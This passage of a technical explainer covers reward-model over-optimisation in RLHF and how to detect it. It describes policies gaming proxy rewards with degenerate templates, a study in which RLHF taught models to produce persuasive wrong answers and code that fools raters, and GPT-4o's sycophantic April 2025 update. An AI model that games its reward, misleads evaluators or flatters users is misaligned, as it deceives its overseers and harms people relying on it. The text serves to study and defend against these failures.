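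Some researchers update the proxy during training without collecting new labels. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, a method that also feeds the policy's hidden states, which change as the policy learns, into the proxy's scoring layer. After each step, R2M retrains this layer and a small component that reads the hidden states, using the proxy's highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt as the "chosen" and "rejected" pair. R2M raised win rates by 5.2% to 8.0% on AlpacaEval 2, an automated test of chatbot answers, and by 6.3% on Reddit summaries. But the labels come from the proxy's own ranking, so if the proxy scores a padded answer highest, R2M trains it to prefer that answer more strongly.

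### Searching for outputs the proxy misjudges

New labels on the policy's outputs expose only the reward model errors that the policy has already reached. Adversarial retraining tries to find errors before the policy reaches them. REFORM, a method introduced in 2025, searches for outputs that a reward model misjudges and adds them to that model's training data.

It is hard to tell when a proxy has misjudged an output, because a high score could also mean that the output is good. People can check the candidates, which requires labels but concentrates them where they are most useful. Developers can also construct pairs whose correct order they already know. For example, Stiennon and colleagues swapped who did what in a summary, which almost certainly makes it worse. If the proxy scores the swapped version higher, it has made a mistake, and developers can add the pair directly to the training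 data.

Constructed pairs cover only the faults that their designers thought of. Retraining can also replace one error with another, as when newer reward models overcorrected for length. Developers therefore need to search the retrained proxy for errors again, and to keep some kinds of error out of the training data so they can be used as a test.

### Costs and remaining errors

Developers can combine these defences, and the best results often came from adding one to a modest KL penalty. If the proxy learned a bias from the original comparisons, such as a preference for long answers, only fresh labels and adversarial retraining give it new evidence about quality. The other methods need no extra labels because they work with what the proxy has already learned.

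| Defence | Extra computing | Extra human labels | Errors it reduces | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble with cautious scoring | Training and running four or five reward models | None | Those that only some members make | Those that all members share |
| Weight averaging | Training several reward models, running one | None | Quirks of individual training runs | Those that all members share |
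| Chi-squared penalty | An additional network in Laidlaw and colleagues' version | None | Overrated responses that the starting policy rarely writes | Those on common responses |
| Gradient penalty | About 1% per step in one experiment | None | Narrow peaks in the score | Broad biases, such as length |
| Discounted updates | Almost none | None | Advantages whose sign a small change would flip | Firmly learned biases |
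| Repeated rounds | A new proxy and more policy training each round | A new batch each round | Those on outputs the policy has begun to write | The raters' own errors |
| Adversarial retraining | The search and a retrained proxy | Some, unless the correct order is known | Those the search finds | Those it misses |

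## Checking the result against people

A gold-model experiment shows how far a proxy departs from another model, not whether the outputs help anyone who reads them. If all the judgements are on a common scale, the amount by which a proxy overrates a response has three parts:

proxy score − benefit to the reader = (proxy score − gold score) + (gold score − people's verdict) + (people's verdict − benefit to the reader)

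The gold-model curves measure the gap between the proxy and the gold model, but not the gap between the gold model and people. That second gap can be large, since reward models of the kind Gao and colleagues used as their gold standard matched a labeller's choice only about 72% of the time. Gao and colleagues also warn that their results might not transfer to real settings, because reward models' scores correlate with one another. Errors that the proxy and the gold model share could make the curve peak too late.

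They call the third part of the error the main limitation of their work. Labellers sometimes choose an output that only appears to do what they want, as with the robotic hand that seemed to grasp a ball. Replacing the gold model with human raters removes the second part of the error but not the third. To detect the third, a developer needs people who can judge better than the original raters, or tasks with known answers.

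### When people judged the whole curve

Stiennon and colleagues measured over-optimisation using human judgements in 2020, two years before the gold-model experiments. They trained several summarisation policies against an earlier, 1.3-billion-parameter version of their reward model. Each policy had a different KL penalty, so optimisation ranged from light to very heavy. Labellers then compared the policies' summaries with human-written references, and the researchers plotted each policy's win rate alongside the rate the reward model predicted.

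Small reductions in the penalty coefficient β moved the policy much further from its starting point. With this reward model, the policy ended 3.8 nats away at a β of 0.10, 9.4 nats away at 0.07 and 19 nats away at 0.05. The most heavily optimised policy reached 250 nats.

As described earlier, the predicted win rate kept climbing while labellers' preference rose and then fell. OpenAI's blog post *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reports that the best summaries had roughly the same predicted reward as the 99th percentile of the human-written references. Beyond that point, the policy typically earned scores that fewer than 1% of the human summaries received, so the reward model had few examples of what such a score should mean. A developer can calculate the same percentile without any new labels and arrange a human check when the policy's average score approaches it. Because the figure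 comes from one task and one reward model, approaching it is a reason to look at the outputs, but scores below it aren't necessarily safe.

At 250 nats the summaries were plainly bad. One post came from a 28-year-old man in San Jose who wanted to take up gymnastics and wondered if he was too old. The policy's summary read "stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???", followed by complaints about his fitness, a string of swearing and "pls". All eight of the published examples contain the triple question mark, the phrase "negatively effecting" and a "pls", whether the post is about a broken fridge or a jealous partner. The policy had learned a template that the reward model scored too highly and was reusing it across posts. Stiennon and colleagues note that the summaries still convey the rough gist of each post.

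The researchers ran a similar test with best-of-n, up to n = 2,048, a KL divergence of about 6.6 nats. Quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level when they selected summaries by ROUGE, the word-overlap metric, than when they used any of three reward models. When best-of-n and reinforcement learning reached the same average reward, labellers judged their summaries about equally good, although reinforcement learning had moved much further in KL divergence. The gold-model experiments later showed much the same pattern.

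Human evaluations can favour the trained model when the judges also supplied its training preferences, because a model tuned to certain people's choices will please them more than a model that was not. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Learning to Summarize with Human Feedback* (2020), the user nostalgebraist pointed out that the final human evaluation seemed to use the same labellers as training. The effect may be modest, since InstructGPT's reward models lost only about three points of accuracy on labellers left out of training. But that test measures differences in taste between labellers and would not detect mistakes that all of them make.

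### Wrong answers that became more convincing

The gymnastics summary is obviously bad, but over-optimisation is harder to catch when the outputs look better as training goes on. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested for this directly, using two tasks with known answers to compare what raters approved with what was correct. (This is a different team from the Wen and colleagues who compared reward models trained on flipped labels.)

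In the first task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The correct answers came from groups of three to five people who worked without a time limit. The researchers trained the model with one of two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on such arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes.

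In the second task, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems, which had an average of 34 tests each. The researchers had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, but they observed that their raters mostly wrote two or three simple tests. They therefore set the training reward to 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. This proxy reward correlated with the raters' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as well as raters correlated with one another (0.63) and better than actual correctness did (0.49).

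For the evaluation, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes per program and could run it. The researchers paid more for correct verdicts and did not tell raters whether the model produced an output before or after training.

| Training reward | Rise in approval | Raters' verdicts that were wrong | Wrong outputs that raters approved |
|---|---|---|---|
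| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. The last column covers only items that the model got wrong both before and after training, so differences in question difficulty cannot explain the rise. After training with the task-specific reward model, raters choosing between two answers were wrong more than half the time.

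Several checks make other explanations unlikely. Raters used their full three minutes on the questions before and after the models' training, and spent slightly longer on programs written after it (558 seconds against 540). Between 71% and 90% of individual raters made more errors after the training, depending on the setting, so the result did not come from a few gullible people. When the researchers rewarded correctness itself, the models became more accurate and their remaining errors misled people far less often, so the fault lay in the reward and not in reinforcement learning itself.

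Training had changed the outputs in ways that made the raters' usual checks less effective. Before training, the model often contradicted itself or cited irrelevant evidence when it defended a wrong answer. Afterwards, its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence, such as a set of economic statistics, was more persuasive. Its programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters gave up reading the code and relied on their own tests, which the wrong programs often passed. One program that passed a rater's tests passed only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the first test a rater tried.

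An invented example shows how this affects an evaluation. Suppose 30% of a model's programs are correct both before and after training, and raters approve 80% of the correct ones both times. They approve 29.6% of the incorrect ones before training and 47.9% after, as in the table.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Programs approved | 44.7% | 57.5% |
| Approved programs that are correct | 53.7% | 41.7% |

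An evaluator who saw only the approval rate would report a 13-point gain. But approval is now a less reliable sign that a program is correct, and someone who relies on approved programs will run into more bugs than before.

This is the danger in using the same kind of rater both to supply the reward and to check the result. The reward model learns what such raters accept, the policy learns to produce it, and the raters then accept it. Recruiting new raters of the same kind and giving them the same few minutes would not solve the problem. None of the programming raters had supplied training labels, yet their approval still rose. Developers could not count on spotting the problem by reading a few samples either, since, as Wen and colleagues point out, they are people too and the same arguments may convince them. An automated detector that uses a model's internal activations did little better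 than chance here, although it had separated good from bad outputs almost perfectly in a model deliberately trained to write flawed code.

The size of the effect probably depends on the time limit. Most people need about a quarter of an hour to read a 5,000-token passage, so a rater with three minutes has to rely on the model's argument. The researchers did not vary the raters' time or skill, and they studied only two small models on two tasks. Still, people without a time limit had established the correct answers to these same questions, so more reading could expose the errors.

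### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The same circularity can arise in a commercial product. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The RLHF Book reproduces an exchange in which a user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, and the model called this "incredibly powerful".

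OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable responses. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company calls this an early assessment and published no measurements, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the increase in sycophancy came from the thumbs data.

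OpenAI had tested the update in several ways before release:

| Test | Result | Why it missed the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Generally good | None of the tests for release measured sycophancy |
| Trial with a small share of users | Users seemed to like the model | The measures included thumbs ratings, users' preferences and usage |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some testers felt the behaviour was slightly off | They were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |

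The user trial was the closest of these to a human audit, but its measures included thumbs-up clicks, the same kind of feedback that had supplied the new reward. A model trained to earn more of them should do well in a trial that counts them. The only contrary evidence was the experts' unease. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers and released the model, a decision it later called wrong.

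The company watched early use over the weekend and by Sunday 27 April had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, so many were exposed even in a few days.

In its first statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted to focusing too much on short-term feedback and said it was revising how it used feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. The fuller account added changes to how it approves a release. OpenAI said it would:

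- add tests for sycophancy to the release process;
- treat problems of behaviour, such as deception and unreliability, as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good;
- give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision;
- let volunteers try some updates before general release.

These promises were made in the week after the episode, so they do not show how well the new process worked. The episode shows the third part of the error most clearly. Users who clicked thumbs-up may have enjoyed the reply, and their clicks recorded that accurately, but the clicks did not record what happened to them after they acted on the advice.

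Public leaderboards have the same weakness when a developer tunes a model to please their voters. According to the RLHF Book, Meta launched Llama 4 with a second-place score on Chatbot Arena, but it had earned that score with an experimental version that wrote long, enthusiastic answers full of emoji. The released version later ranked far down the list.

### An audit of the finished policy

A developer can build a check that avoids these traps by comparing an early checkpoint (a saved version of the policy) with a late one. The early checkpoint should come from a point at which the policy had already improved but optimisation was still light. The audit then runs as follows:

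1. Draw new prompts that played no part in training, and have both checkpoints respond to each.
2. Recruit raters who supplied no training labels. Give them enough time to check the claims in a response, and use specialists where the subject calls for it.
3. Show each pair in random order, without saying which checkpoint wrote which response or what the study expects to find.
4. Collect one verdict per pair from these raters, and a second set of verdicts on the same pairs from ordinary raters working at their usual speed.
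5. Include some tasks with known answers, and record how often raters approve a wrong one.

Comparing the two groups in step 4 can reveal the pattern that Wen and colleagues found. If hurried raters prefer the late checkpoint and careful ones prefer the early checkpoint, the policy has probably learned to look better than it is. If both groups prefer the early checkpoint, ordinary over-optimisation is the more likely explanation.

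Raters may prefer the late checkpoint only because its responses are longer, so the comparison needs to control for length. Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicted each choice from which policies were being compared and the log ratio of the summaries' lengths. Setting the log ratio to zero estimates the win rate for summaries of equal length. For their largest policy, this lowered the win rate over the reference summaries from about 70% to 65%.

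Labellers' standards can also shift during a long project. To detect this, Stiennon and colleagues included comparisons between their starting model and the human references in most batches. Since these two sources stayed the same, a change in the win rate between them would have meant that the labellers' standards had shifted. The rate stayed roughly constant.

The number of comparisons depends on the smallest decline worth detecting. Suppose the early checkpoint's responses beat a set of reference responses 55% of the time and the late checkpoint's only 50%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the early checkpoint should then beat the late one 55% of the time when raters compare them directly. The audit has to distinguish that 55% from the 50% expected if the two were equally good. With a 5% risk of a false alarm (in a two-sided test) and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number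 of comparisons is

n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05]² ≈ 783

The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm risk and the 0.842 from the chance of detection.

Comparing each checkpoint with the references instead takes four times as many judgements. The audit then has to estimate two win rates, each with its own sampling error, and the formula becomes

n per checkpoint = (1.96 + 0.842)² × (0.55 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.05² ≈ 1,562

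| Difference to detect | Judgements for an 80% chance | For a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Early beats late 55% of the time, compared directly | 783 | 1,047 |
| 55% and 50% against the same references | 3,124 | 4,182 |
| Approval of wrong outputs rises from 29.6% to 47.9% | 216 | 288 |

The last row uses Wen and colleagues' programming result. A rise that large can be detected with only 108 wrong outputs from each checkpoint, so a developer with a supply of known answers can run this test first. Detecting a smaller rise would take many more wrong outputs.

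At ten minutes each, 783 careful comparisons take about 130 hours. Collecting several ratings of each pair is a poor use of that time when the aim is an average over prompts. If raters agree 73% of the time, as in the summarisation project, their verdicts on the same pair have a correlation of about 0.46. Using three raters per pair would then take 1 + 2 × 0.46 = 1.92 times as many judgements for the same precision, or about 1,500 instead of 783. Repeated ratings are still worthwhile for the items with known answers if people have to establish those answers first.

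If raters choose the early checkpoint in at least 419 of 783 comparisons, or 53.5%, its lead is statistically reliable. A result nearer to 50% does not prove that the late checkpoint is as good, because the margin of error is 3.5 points either way. If the late checkpoint wins, one from the middle of the run could be better than both. Testing several checkpoints raises the risk of mistaking chance for a real difference, so each test needs a stricter threshold and more comparisons.

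Before any verdicts arrive, the developer should write down the threshold and what happens if the late checkpoint fails. The plan should also cover what to do if careful raters object but every other measure looks good, the decision OpenAI faced in April 2025.
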